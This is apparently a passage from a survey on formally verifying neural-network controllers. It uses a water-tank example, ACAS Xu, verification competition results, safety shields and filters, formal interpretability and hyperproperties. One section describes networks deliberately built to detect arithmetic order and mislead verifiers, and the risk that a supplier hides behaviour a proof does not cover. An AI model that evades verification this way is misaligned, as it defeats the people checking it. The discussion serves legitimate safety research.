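When bounds leave a question open, a verifier can settle it by splitting into cases. A ReLU unit is a linear function of its input when active and zero when inactive. Fixing the state of every unit makes the network linear, and linear programming can then determine whether an unwanted output is possible in that case. However, n units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on every network. Their algorithm extends the simplex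 method for linear programs. It lets a unit's values temporarily violate the ReLU function, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit into cases only when repairs are not enough. In their experiments, many units never had to be split.

Most of today's leading tools use branch-and-bound instead. They calculate linear bounds for the whole input set and stop if these settle the question. If not, they split an undecided unit or the input set into two cases and calculate new bounds for each. The resulting proof covers which outputs are possible, but not the intermediate computations that produce them.

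### From single decisions to whole runs

The most direct way to extend this to a closed loop is unrolling. The engineer writes out k copies of the network, links them with the environment model, and uses a solver to search for a run of k steps that violates the formula. For the one-unit controller, starting at 50 litres, the solver finds no violation in five steps. With six steps, it finds a violating run with levels 50, 52, 54, 56, 58, 60 and 59.5. The valve closes at 60 and opens again one second later, which breaks the three-second rule. The five-step result was correct, but it covered only five seconds. Each extra step adds another copy of the network, and therefore more units to split.

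*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to learned policies that control how fast a sender puts data on the internet, the quality of streamed video, and the scheduling of jobs on a computing cluster. It proved that the policies met some natural requirements and found specific scenarios in which they violated other basic ones.

An inductive invariant covers runs of any length. For the one-unit controller started at 50 litres, the interval from 50 to 62 litres is one:

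1. The starting level, 50, lies in the interval.
2. From any level of at least 50 and below 60, the controller opens the valve. The level then rises by 0 to 2 litres, so it stays between 50 and 62.
3. From any level between 60 and 62, the controller closes the valve. The level then falls by 0 to 1 litre, so it stays between 59 and 62.

The tank therefore never overflows or runs dry, however long it operates. The second and third steps each need an input-output proof, and a verifier has to divide the interval to find them. If it analyzes the interval from 50 to 62 as a whole, it gets the undecided row of the table. It must then allow for both commands at every level and can conclude only that the next level lies between 49 and 64, a problem it avoids by splitting the interval at 60.

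This invariant contains only levels, so it cannot prove anything about how long the valve holds its setting. Like the hand-written rule with a single threshold at 50 litres, the controller can break the three-second rule repeatedly near its threshold. For example, at levels of 60.2, 59.5 and 61.5 litres, it closes, opens and closes the valve.

More training would not fix this as long as the network reads only the level. Any such network that starts with the valve open must close it at some higher level, or the tank could overflow. On the way up, there must be two levels less than a litre apart, with the valve open at the lower one and closed at the higher one. The water can rise to the higher level and fall back, keeping the valve closed for only a second. If the valve starts closed, the same argument works on the way down. To satisfy the whole specification, the network needs either an input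 that records how long the valve has held its setting or a component that enforces the rule on the network's output.

The invariant from 50 to 62 was easy to guess. Reachable-set computation can find such a set automatically by calculating where the system can be after one step, two steps and so on. From 50 litres, the level can be anywhere from 50 to 52 after one second, 50 to 54 after two seconds, and 50 to 60 after five seconds. After six seconds the range extends almost to 62 and then stops growing, so it is an invariant. For a system with several variables, the exact set soon becomes too complicated to compute, so tools enclose it in a simpler shape. Like an abstraction, this over-approximation cannot miss a violation, but each step adds some states that the system never reaches, and the error grows because later steps are computed from those states too. If the enclosure overlaps the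 unsafe states, the tool cannot determine whether the system can actually reach them.

Engineers can also describe an invariant with a function called a barrier certificate. This function B of the state is at most 0 at the start, is positive in every unsafe state, and stays at most 0 from each step to the next. For the tank, B(level) = (level − 56)² − 36 works, because it is at most 0 exactly when the level is between 50 and 62. To prove that something eventually happens, engineers can use a function that keeps falling. If the households never draw more than half a litre per second, the level rises by at least half a litre each second while the valve is open, so 60 − level falls by at least that much. Starting at 10, 60 − level reaches 0 within 20 seconds, which proves that the valve eventually closes.

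For larger systems, the certificate can be a neural network. Researchers train it with the controller or afterwards, then verify that it meets the conditions at every state. The controller, the system's dynamics and the certificate can be combined into a single network, which turns the closed-loop question back into an input-output question. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the annual competition for verifiers, which included twelve such problems for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all twelve, proving six certificates correct and finding counterexamples for the other six. A trained certificate can therefore look plausible and still be wrong, so the guarantee comes from the verification.

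### ACAS Xu

Much of this research developed around ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft, the "ownship", to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or reports that there is no conflict with a nearby intruder. The original design stored its advice in a very large table. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks, which take up about a thousandth of the space. Each network has 300 ReLU units, and the system chooses which network to use based on the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude.

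Dedicated tools before Reluplex could handle networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove several properties of the ACAS Xu networks. For example, they proved that a network always outputs "no conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never does if the intruder is close and on a collision course. They also proved that for certain inputs, small disturbances do not change the advice.

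None of these results shows that the aircraft avoid each other. The system is meant to satisfy a closed-loop property, roughly G ¬collision, which depends on how the aircraft responds to a turn and what the networks advise in the following seconds. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that property under favourable assumptions. Both aircraft flew at constant speed, the intruder flew straight, the sensors were perfect, and the ownship followed all advice exactly and immediately. They defined a collision as the aircraft being within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude, and checked for one once per second.

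Their method avoids analysing the inside of the networks. It rounds the state of the system to a grid before passing it to a network, so that only finitely many inputs are possible and a computer can run the network on all the relevant ones. It then works backwards:

1. Divide the collision states into small sets, about 1.27 million in the first attempt.
2. For each set, calculate exactly which states could have led to it one second earlier.
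3. Discard the states in which the networks would have given different advice.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin.

The rounded system is safe if every set runs out of earlier states, but the search usually found a collision in less than a minute. The aircraft also collided when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks, without rounding. In one case, a slow ownship turned as soon as the intruder came into range but could not get out of the way. In another, the ownship was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path.

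Some of these cases would have been hard to find by random testing. When the altitude difference was changing during an encounter, random testing found an average of 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million simulations. Over 150 million simulations, the fastest ownship in any of those collisions flew at 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

The method also proved that the rounded system had no collisions under a narrower range of conditions, with the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It applies to the system with rounding, so an operator who wanted the guarantee would have to keep the rounding step in the deployed software. But the method works for a network of any size or type that has few enough inputs to enumerate.

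### Network sizes and success rates in 2026

When researchers first posed the ACAS Xu input-output problems, some took days to solve and the solver runs on others never finished. At the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that used linear bounds but never split cases, proved only 54 of the 139, which shows how much case-splitting contributes.

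The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94%. The problems included databases, power grids and aircraft maintenance as well as image recognition. The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to the 138 million of an image classifier. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, because some problems for that classifier allow only a single pixel to change, while other benchmarks include problems with much smaller networks that no tool could solve. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 problems about image classifiers trained to resist small disturbances, and no other tool solved more.

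The 94% does not estimate how often verification would succeed on a randomly chosen network, because the problems are selected. Researchers, including the tools' developers, propose them, and the participants vote on which ones belong in the main part. Some proposers also remove problems that are too easy.

Closed-loop tools work on a much smaller scale. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four of them on 12 benchmarks, including cruise control, a quadrotor and a spacecraft. No controller has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. Several benchmarks have more than one version. CORA settled 21 of the 23 versions it attempted, proving that the property holds in 14 and finding a violation in 7. One of the proofs, for a pole balanced on a cart, covers only a smaller set of starting states. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN,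 settled 21 of 22.

The cruise control benchmark is typical. A network with five layers of 20 neurons adjusts a car's acceleration every tenth of a second. The car ahead brakes, and the tool must prove that a safe distance remains for the next five seconds, for every combination of starting positions and speeds within given ranges. CORA and CROWN-Reach each proved this in about three seconds. All 12 specifications have a time limit, of at most 40 seconds, so they are weaker than an LTL formula that begins with G and applies to an infinite trace. To prove such a formula, a tool would also have to show that the reachable set stops growing, or find an invariant in some other way.

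The unsolved benchmark is a spacecraft that must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from another craft. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's enclosure of the reachable states grew too large to be useful. Another tool, JuliaReach, found a proof for half the range of starting speeds. The pole-on-a-cart benchmark is difficult because its controller acts 50 times per second, so ten seconds involve 500 steps through the network and environment, each of which can add to the over-approximation.

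An engineer can make a network easier to verify by training it differently. One benchmark, about steering a robot past an obstacle, includes two networks with the same architecture. The first was trained in the ordinary way and the second was trained on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

Small differences in the environment model can also change the result. In most of these benchmarks, the network reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command in between, but the tool immrax models the network as reacting continuously. For a simple pendulum, the other three tools correctly proved that the specification holds in their model, and immrax correctly found a run that violates it in its own.

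### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is a program and can be wrong, and rounding is a common source of error. The theory behind most verifiers assumes exact real numbers, but the verifier and the deployed network both compute in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used this gap to find images that a network misclassified even though a supposedly exact verifier had declared the network robust there.

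The tank's controller has the same weakness near 60 litres. In common 32-bit arithmetic, a level of 59.9999999 litres is stored as exactly 60, so the running network closes the valve although the exact formula would open it. An error in the other direction could take the level slightly above 62 litres, outside the invariant. A margin solves this problem, because the interval from 50 to 63 litres is an inductive invariant for every controller that opens the valve below 51 litres and closes it above 61, whatever it does in between.

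A margin helps against small errors, but a network can also turn a small error into a large one. The order of operations can change a floating-point sum. With 64-bit numbers, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A network that contains such a sum can behave differently on the verifier's computer and on the computer that controls the tank. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations, and misled every verifier they tested. They distinguish theoretical soundness, where the verifier's bounds contain the exact output, from practical soundness, where the bounds contain whatever the deployed hardware computes, and argue that practical soundness requires much more computation.

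These networks were designed to deceive, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. The result matters most when the user does not trust the network's supplier, who could hide behaviour that a proof covering only exact arithmetic would not rule out.

Verification tools also make ordinary mistakes. The 2026 competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, and several tools lost points. The organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, and one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA. They usually do not know the right answer in advance, so a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. To test for such errors, two benchmarks include problems with known answers or with counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find.

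"Verified" also means different things for different tools. SobolBox, for example, sometimes samples many inputs and then reports that a property holds, which its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Its developers had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write it over two months.

One response is to make the verifier produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check. Then it doesn't matter who wrote the verifier or whether it has bugs, as long as the checker is correct. For a ReLU network, the certificate can list the cases and give a short contradiction for each. Take the claim that the tank's controller opens the valve at every level up to 4 litres. A counterexample would have level ≤ 4 and y ≤ 0, and there are two cases:

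- **The unit is inactive.** Then y = 5, which contradicts y ≤ 0.
- **The unit is active.** Then 0.1·level − 1 ≥ 0. Multiplying by 10 gives level − 10 ≥ 0, and adding 4 − level ≥ 0 gives −6 ≥ 0, which is false.

A checker only has to confirm, in exact arithmetic, that the cases are complete and that the multiplications and additions are right. Certificates for large networks can be very long, because each case needs its own contradiction. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition, so for now anyone who accepts most of its proofs has to trust the tools that produced them. The objection of Szász and colleagues also still applies, because this kind of certificate covers the network computed in exact arithmetic, not the floating-point program that runs on the device.

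### Running the shield only where verification fails

Verification often shows that a network is safe on most inputs but not all. Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents on each of two simulated navigation tasks, and none was safe on every input. In the simpler task, Particle World, the five best agents had no collisions in 100 random trials, but for each of them, a verifier found inputs that could lead to a collision.

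A shield prevented all collisions in tests of those five agents, but it was expensive to run. It changed only 5 to 11% of their actions, yet it had to check every one, and an episode took 31 to 40 times as much computing time as without it. Corsi and colleagues therefore use verification to decide when the shield can be switched off:

1. A fast program divides the space of inputs into regions and uses random samples to estimate which regions are safe.
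2. A verifier checks each region that appears safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region counts as unsafe.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones. This makes it quicker to look up whether the current input lies in one of them.
4. While the agent operates, the shield runs only when the current input lies in an unsafe region.

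The merged regions may include some safe inputs, so the shield sometimes runs unnecessarily, but it always runs when needed. In Particle World the shield was active 29 to 45% of the time, and the computing time fell to between 13 and 22 times that of the unshielded agent. Verification took 1.5 to 2.25 hours per agent but had to be done only once. In the second task, which models a robot without a map, the shield was active 1 to 62% of the time. There the researchers skipped the verifier to save time and relied on the random samples, so the guarantee is only probabilistic.

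The combination keeps the shield's guarantee only if the verifier shows that the shield would have allowed the network's action. Showing that the action causes no violation in the next second is not enough. For the tank, the interval bounds for the one-unit controller show that the shield would have allowed the action whenever the valve is free to switch, so the shield has to run only for the two seconds after each switch.

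## What does a proof about the wrapper leave unsaid about the model inside it?

The correctness theorem for shields holds for every learner. This makes it practical, because nobody has to analyse the network, but it also means the theorem can't be used to tell one learner from another.

Suppose two trained policies control identical tanks behind identical shields. The regulating policy behaves like the two-threshold rule from the first section, which switches at 20 and 80 litres. The always-open policy outputs "open" at every step. Both tanks start at 50 litres. The regulating policy keeps its tank between 19 and 82 litres, so its shield never intervenes. In the other tank, the shield closes the valve when the level passes 97 litres and keeps it closed until the level drops to 93. Once that tank has filled up, its level stays between 92 and 99 litres.

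Both tanks satisfy the whole specification, including the three-second rule. But without its shield, the always-open policy can overflow the tank in 25 seconds, because the level rises by 2 litres per second when nobody draws water.

This policy would show up in the shield's log, which records a correction every time the tank fills up. But the log covers only the states that the system visits. Another policy could match the regulating one up to 90 litres and output "open" above that. Starting from 50 litres, it would never reach 90, so its log would be the same as the regulating policy's.

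Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training because a trained policy may still contain unsafe actions. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) allows discarding the shield once the learner has found an optimal policy, but recommends keeping it on if that policy has no safety guarantee of its own.

The problem also remains with a preemptive shield, which hides unsafe actions from the learner. The learner never tries those actions during training, so training never corrects the network's scores for them. If an engineer removes the shield, one of those untested actions may have the highest score.

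### Policies that lose their filter

Two recent robotics experiments measured what happens when the filter is removed. Both used control barrier functions instead of shields computed from LTL formulas. A control barrier function h assigns a number to each state, with h ≥ 0 in safe states. The filter makes the smallest change to a proposed action that keeps h from falling too fast as it approaches zero. It therefore enforces the invariant G(h ≥ 0), but no timing rules like the tank's. Like a post-posed shield, it replaces unsafe actions before they reach the environment.

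Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles and tested each policy in 1,000 random environments:

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with a filter but no safety reward did worse when the filter was removed than a policy trained without a filter. A plausible reason is that it had learned to steer towards the goal and leave the obstacles to the filter. The safety reward removed most of this dependence by penalising proposals that the filter had to change.

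Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, found a larger effect in teams of robots. They used soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train three simulated robots behind a filter. Without the filter, all the robots reached their goals, but 98.3% of episodes included a collision.

They give two reasons. One is action aliasing, a term from *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) for many unsafe proposals leading to the same safe action and therefore earning the same reward. In the earlier example of a tank at 98 litres with a valve that can open partway, the filter reduces every opening above 0.5 to 0.5. Proposals of 0.6 and 1.0 earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the less dangerous one. The other is missing data. The filter keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the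 policy gets no training in the states it may enter once the filter is gone.

Gadipudi and colleagues address both problems. Their learning algorithm uses only the actions that the robots executed. They also generate artificial near-collision states, calculate what the filter would do in each, and train the policy to do the same, a step called distillation. In the same setting, the executed-actions algorithm alone reduced collisions from 98.3% to 8.0% of episodes, and adding distillation reduced them to zero. When the same policies controlled teams of 16, robots collided in every episode without distillation and in 7% of episodes with it.

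They also tested their own version of Yang and colleagues' method. With robots that control their acceleration, a single robot collided in 3 to 4% of episodes, while teams of three had collisions in 23 to 67%. So a safety reward that works for one robot can fail for a team.

Distillation comes with a theorem about the unfiltered policy. Let ν be the amount by which the policy's action breaks the filter's constraint, α the filter's limit on how fast h may fall relative to its value, and Δt the length of a step. For robots that control their velocity directly:

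```
h(next state) ≥ (1 − αΔt)·h(current state) − Δt·ν
```

If ν never exceeds some bound b and the robot starts in a safe state, h never falls below −b/α. This is because if h is at least −b/α now, then at the next step it is at least −(1 − αΔt)·b/α − Δt·b, which equals −b/α. The states with h ≥ −b/α are therefore an inductive invariant, and errors do not build up over time. The robots cannot collide as long as b/α is smaller than the safety margin built into h.

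The theorem needs a bound on ν in the states the robots visit, but training measures ν in sampled states. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore assume that the policy visits each region at most a fixed number of times as often as training samples it, which gives them a bound on the probability of a collision. For robots that control their acceleration, rounding time to discrete steps can use up most of the margin, so the researchers relied on tests. In 17 of 18 flights with small quadrotors, every drone reached its goal without contact.

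Other researchers design policies to depend on the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains policies to "cooperate with the filter" by avoiding unnecessary overrides, and treats it as critical that training and deployment use the same filter. The resulting guarantee applies to the policy and filter together, and neither should run alone.

### Three levels of claim

People who call a learned system "verified" may be making any of three claims, each of which requires different evidence:

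| Claim about | Tank example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered actions | The valve never receives a command that leaves the winning region. | A proof about the shield and the environment model |
| Input-output behaviour | The network outputs "close" at every level above 93 litres. | A proof about the network over that range of inputs |
| Internal computation | The network predicts an overflow and acts to prevent it. | A tested account of what its units represent and how they affect the output |

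The always-open policy shows that a claim about filtered actions does not imply one about input-output behaviour. To see why input-output behaviour does not settle the internal computation, compare the one-unit controller from the previous section with another one-unit network:

```
A:  y = 5 − ReLU(0.1·level − 1)
B:  y = 100 − ReLU(level + 40)
```

Networks A and B both open the valve below 60 litres and close it at 60 or above, so every theorem about one network's commands also holds for the other's. But B's hidden unit, unlike A's, has a natural interpretation. It equals the level the tank would reach after 20 more seconds of filling at the maximum rate, and B closes the valve when this forecast reaches 100 litres.

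As long as the input is a tank level, this difference cannot affect the water. It matters when someone changes the network or uses it outside the range that the proof covers. Suppose an engineer moves network B to a 200-litre tank and changes the 100 in its formula to 200. If the hidden unit is a forecast, this is the right change, and the valve now closes at 160 litres, again 20 seconds before a possible overflow. The engineer could not have learned which number to change from a theorem about the original commands.

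### Writing formulas about activations

One way to reach the internal level might be to include the network's activations, the values of its hidden units, in the trace. Nothing in LTL prevents this. The labelling function can make the proposition "alarm" true whenever the hidden unit in B exceeds 100. The engineer can then try to prove

```
G(alarm → close)
```

This formula holds because the unit exceeds 100 exactly when the level exceeds 60. Verifiers already bound hidden units to bound the output, so existing methods can produce such proofs.

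The proof concerns the value of a unit inside the network, and it holds whether the engineer names that unit "alarm", "predicts an overflow" or "prefers a low level". Whether the value represents a prediction, a preference or an intention is a separate, empirical question. Researchers can look for evidence by checking whether the unit is active in the right situations, whether changing its value changes the behaviour as expected, and whether both results hold on new inputs.

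This evidence is always finite, whereas a formula that begins with G covers every step of every run. Suppose a unit was active in every test in which a network was about to cause an overflow. Researchers call it "intends to overflow" and prove G ¬intends for a new version of the network. The theorem would still hold if the new version caused overflows without using that unit. In the extreme case, training could reduce the network to the constant y = 5, which is the always-open policy. Its hidden units would then have no effect on the output and could all be zero, in which case the formula would hold.

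*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), proves something more modest about the inside of a network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer networks into parts that people can understand. One of their basic concepts is the circuit, a subset of a network's components that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour. They usually test a circuit by holding all other components constant and comparing outputs on sample inputs.

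Hadad and colleagues replace the samples with a proof. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and a verifier proves that the two outputs differ by at most a chosen amount for every input in a continuous region. Their algorithm finds a small circuit by removing components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds. On image-recognition networks, tiny changes to the input made circuits found by sampling stop matching the full network.

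Such a proof shows that a circuit is sufficient, but not that it is the only explanation. In one example, a network takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and combines the outputs of six components with exclusive-or (XOR), which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. The network outputs x₂. One component that copies x₂ is a faithful circuit. So is a pair of other components that compute x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, because the XOR of their outputs is also x₂. These circuits describe different computations, even though neither would still output x₂ if a component were removed.

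### Compact proofs

Researchers can also use an explanation of a network to shorten a proof about its behaviour. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each had one layer and about 8,300 parameters, and its task was to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

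The researchers found that these networks work in two steps. The attention mechanism, which determines how much each input contributes, gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it. The network then copies whatever received the most weight. Each proof uses some of this explanation and assumes the worst about everything it leaves out:

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
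|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing; it runs all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the network | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | Also the greater weight of larger numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Low-rank | Also simplified versions of two matrices | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force. Because attention computes a weighted average, if the network is right on certain simpler sequences, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original sequence. The proof therefore only has to check the simpler sequences.

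The shorter proofs lose accuracy because the explanation is not exact. The parts it leaves out look like small random noise and have little effect in practice. But unless we can show how these errors combine, the proof must allow for the worst case. Without a special technique for limiting the errors, the low-rank proof guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless noise, and suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors don't add up. More layers give the errors more opportunities to add up.

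Even the best of these theorems concerns accuracy, so it is a claim only about the model's inputs and outputs. The explanation helps to find the proof, and a tight bound from a short proof is evidence that the explanation is good. Accuracy is also an average, so a proved accuracy of 95.3% allows errors on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. A single error can violate a formula that begins with G.

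Later research used compact proofs to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that learn to combine operations, such as two successive shuffles of five objects. It turned its own explanation and earlier ones into proofs, and concluded that the earlier ones did not fully account for the networks' behaviour. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) formally proved how the ReLU layer works in networks that do clock arithmetic. Previous explanations had left that layer as a black box. These tasks have exact mathematical answers, which makes it easier to recognise the algorithm a network has learned than it would be for a task such as driving carefully, which has no exact answer.

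### Verifying a simpler copy

If a network is too complicated to analyse, an engineer can extract a simpler model that imitates it and verify that instead. The best-known method is VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018. It trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, to copy a network's choices. The training concentrates on situations that the tree itself gets into and on choices where a mistake would have serious consequences. Bastani and his colleagues verified trees for tasks such as playing a simplified game of Pong and balancing a pole on a cart. In the same year, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav extracted finite automata from recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time.

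For the tank's one-unit controller, the tree needs only one test, whether the level is below 60. This copy is exact, so any proof about the tree also applies to the network. Usually the copy is approximate, and the difference is called the fidelity gap. If a tree gives the same command as the network in 99.9% of steps, with one step per second, they disagree about once every 17 minutes on average. A single disagreement may be enough to violate the formula, and the disagreements may occur in the rare situations that matter most.

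An engineer can avoid the gap by deploying the tree instead of the network, though the tree may perform worse. Otherwise, someone has to prove that the network agrees with the tree wherever the safety proof depends on it, which means verifying the network.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that every fixed-precision transformer that accepts or rejects strings of symbols can be copied exactly as an LTL formula, with positions in the string taking the place of time steps. The formula is at most exponentially larger than the transformer. For some families of transformers, however, no much smaller formula exists, and an equivalent automaton must be doubly exponentially larger. The proof uses transformers whose size grows only polynomially with N but which can count to 2^(2ᴺ), a number with 309 digits when N = 10. An exact copy may therefore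 be far too large to store or read.

### How hard transformers are to verify

The same paper shows that deciding whether one of these transformers accepts at least one string is EXPSPACE-complete. In the worst case, the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. Deciding whether two of them accept the same strings is equally hard.

Whether a network accepts any input may sound like an artificial question, but most verification problems contain it. To prove that a network never approves a request without a valid signature, for example, one must show that no input both lacks a signature and leads to approval. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, by Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), analyses this question for transformer encoders, which read a whole input and classify it. The answer depends on what the encoder can do:

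- **Unlimited input length and precision.** The problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every encoder. It remains undecidable if precision may grow only slowly, with the logarithm of the input length.
- **Limited input length.** The problem is decidable. For the same class of encoders, it is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary, as a row of marks, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary, where a short number can stand for a very long input.
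- **Fixed precision, as on real hardware.** The problem is decidable but NEXPTIME-hard in general, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

Real language models have limited input length and fixed precision, so undecidability does not apply to them, and in principle a computer could try every input. Gross and colleagues did this for a model that takes four numbers as input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to try.

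These results rule out an automatic method that always gives a correct answer for every such transformer. Methods that sometimes end without an answer are still possible, as are proofs about particular networks. Verifying ReLU networks is also intractable in the worst case, yet the best tools solve most competition problems. How well tools will do on transformers depends on whether trained networks are easier to analyse than the worst cases in these theorems.

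### When the inside may not matter

An engineer might reply that the tank's owner cares about water on the floor, not about what the network represents. If the wrapper blocks every harmful action, it makes no difference whether the network would have caused an overflow without it. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) defends a general form of this view. The same model can have different consequences when its permissions, tools or users change, so the thing to verify is the whole system around it.

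Keeping safety outside the model doesn't have to reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy can ignore safety during training and still match the best performance of any safe policy, if the filter prevents every violation and restricts the policy no more than necessary.

This reply is correct for the tank as described, but it holds only if every route from the model to a possible harm passes through the wrapper. If the network also controls the heater, the tank's shield does not prevent scalding water, because its formula covers only the level and the valve. The wrapper also needs a safe action in every state it can reach, and the operator must keep it running for as long as the model acts. If someone copies only the network into another product, the guarantee does not apply there.

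A safety proof also does not show that the system is useful. Gopinath points out that a system that refuses every task satisfies a limit on permitted behaviour, and therefore also requires that the system be able to produce a certain set of behaviours. The always-open policy keeps its tank almost full, which may be expensive to heat, and no shield for the tank's specification will correct this.

Finally, the environment has to behave as the model used to build the shield assumes. If the pressure in the water main rises and 3 litres per second flow in, both shields may stop blocking actions, and the difference between the two policies starts to matter. If this happens when both tanks hold 50 litres, with both valves open and nobody drawing water, the regulating policy closes its valve at 80 litres, while the always-open policy lets its tank overflow within 17 seconds.

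## What can go wrong between the requirement and the formula?

Every proof described so far assumes that its formula correctly expresses the requirement. People state requirements in ordinary language, such as "treat both tenants fairly" or "close the valve when the alarm sounds". Some of these have no LTL equivalent. Others do, but an engineer may write a different formula by mistake, and the proof then guarantees a different property from the one required.

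### Requirements that compare runs

A system satisfies an LTL formula when each of its traces does. The formula therefore applies to one trace at a time, but many privacy and fairness requirements concern the relation between two traces.

Suppose a landlord can see an indicator light on the tank, and the tenant does not want it to reveal whether anyone is at home. This is a case of non-interference, which means that secret inputs have no effect on what an outsider can observe. To keep the example small, suppose the tenant is either at home for a whole run or away for a whole run, and consider two traces:

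- **Trace A:** the tenant is at home and the light is always on.
- **Trace B:** the tenant is away and the light is always off.

No LTL formula expresses the requirement. Suppose some formula φ did. The landlord learns nothing from a light that is always on, so a system with such a light must satisfy φ. Trace A is one of its traces, so φ is true of trace A. Likewise, φ is true of trace B, which comes from a system whose light is always off. But a system whose light is on exactly when the tenant is at home produces only traces A and B, so it also satisfies φ, even though the landlord can tell from the light whether the tenant is at home. So φ does not express the requirement after all. *Hypercontracts* (2021) makes a similar argument about a circuit with a secret input.

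Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such requirements "hyperproperties" in 2008, as *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) recounts. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of traces. A system has a hyperproperty if the set of all its traces is one of those permitted sets.

Robustness and equal treatment are hyperproperties too. A controller is robust if two runs with slightly different sensor readings lead to the same commands. A system that rations hot water treats two tenants equally if each gets the same answer as the other would in the same situation. A run in which one tenant gets no hot water is unfair only if the other would have got some, and checking that requires comparing it with a different run.

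Katz and colleagues could still prove a form of robustness for the ACAS Xu networks because they fixed one input in advance. The network's advice for that input was then a known constant, and they could check the advice for each nearby input against it separately. Robustness for all pairs of inputs is a much stronger requirement. The tank's one-unit controller fails it because the controller opens the valve at 59.99 litres and closes it at 60. Any controller that opens the valve at some levels and closes it at others fails too, so the engineer must also decide where the requirement applies.

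HyperLTL, an extension of LTL, can express these requirements because its formulas can refer to several traces at once. The tenant's requirement becomes:

```
∀π. ∀π′. G(light_π ↔ light_π′)
```

For any two runs π and π′, the light must be in the same state at every step. When a formula contains only "for all" quantifiers, an ordinary LTL model checker can still check it by self-composition, which *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) describes. The engineer treats two copies of the system as one larger system, so that a single trace contains both runs. The tank's 600 combinations would become 600², or 360,000.

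This is not enough if the light also flickers at random, because two runs may then differ for harmless reasons. A suitable requirement would be that for any two runs, there is a third with the tenant's movements from one and the light from the other. "There is" adds an existential quantifier, which self-composition alone cannot handle. A shield, like Schneider's monitors, observes only one run, so it cannot compare runs at all.

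### Possibility, probability and degree

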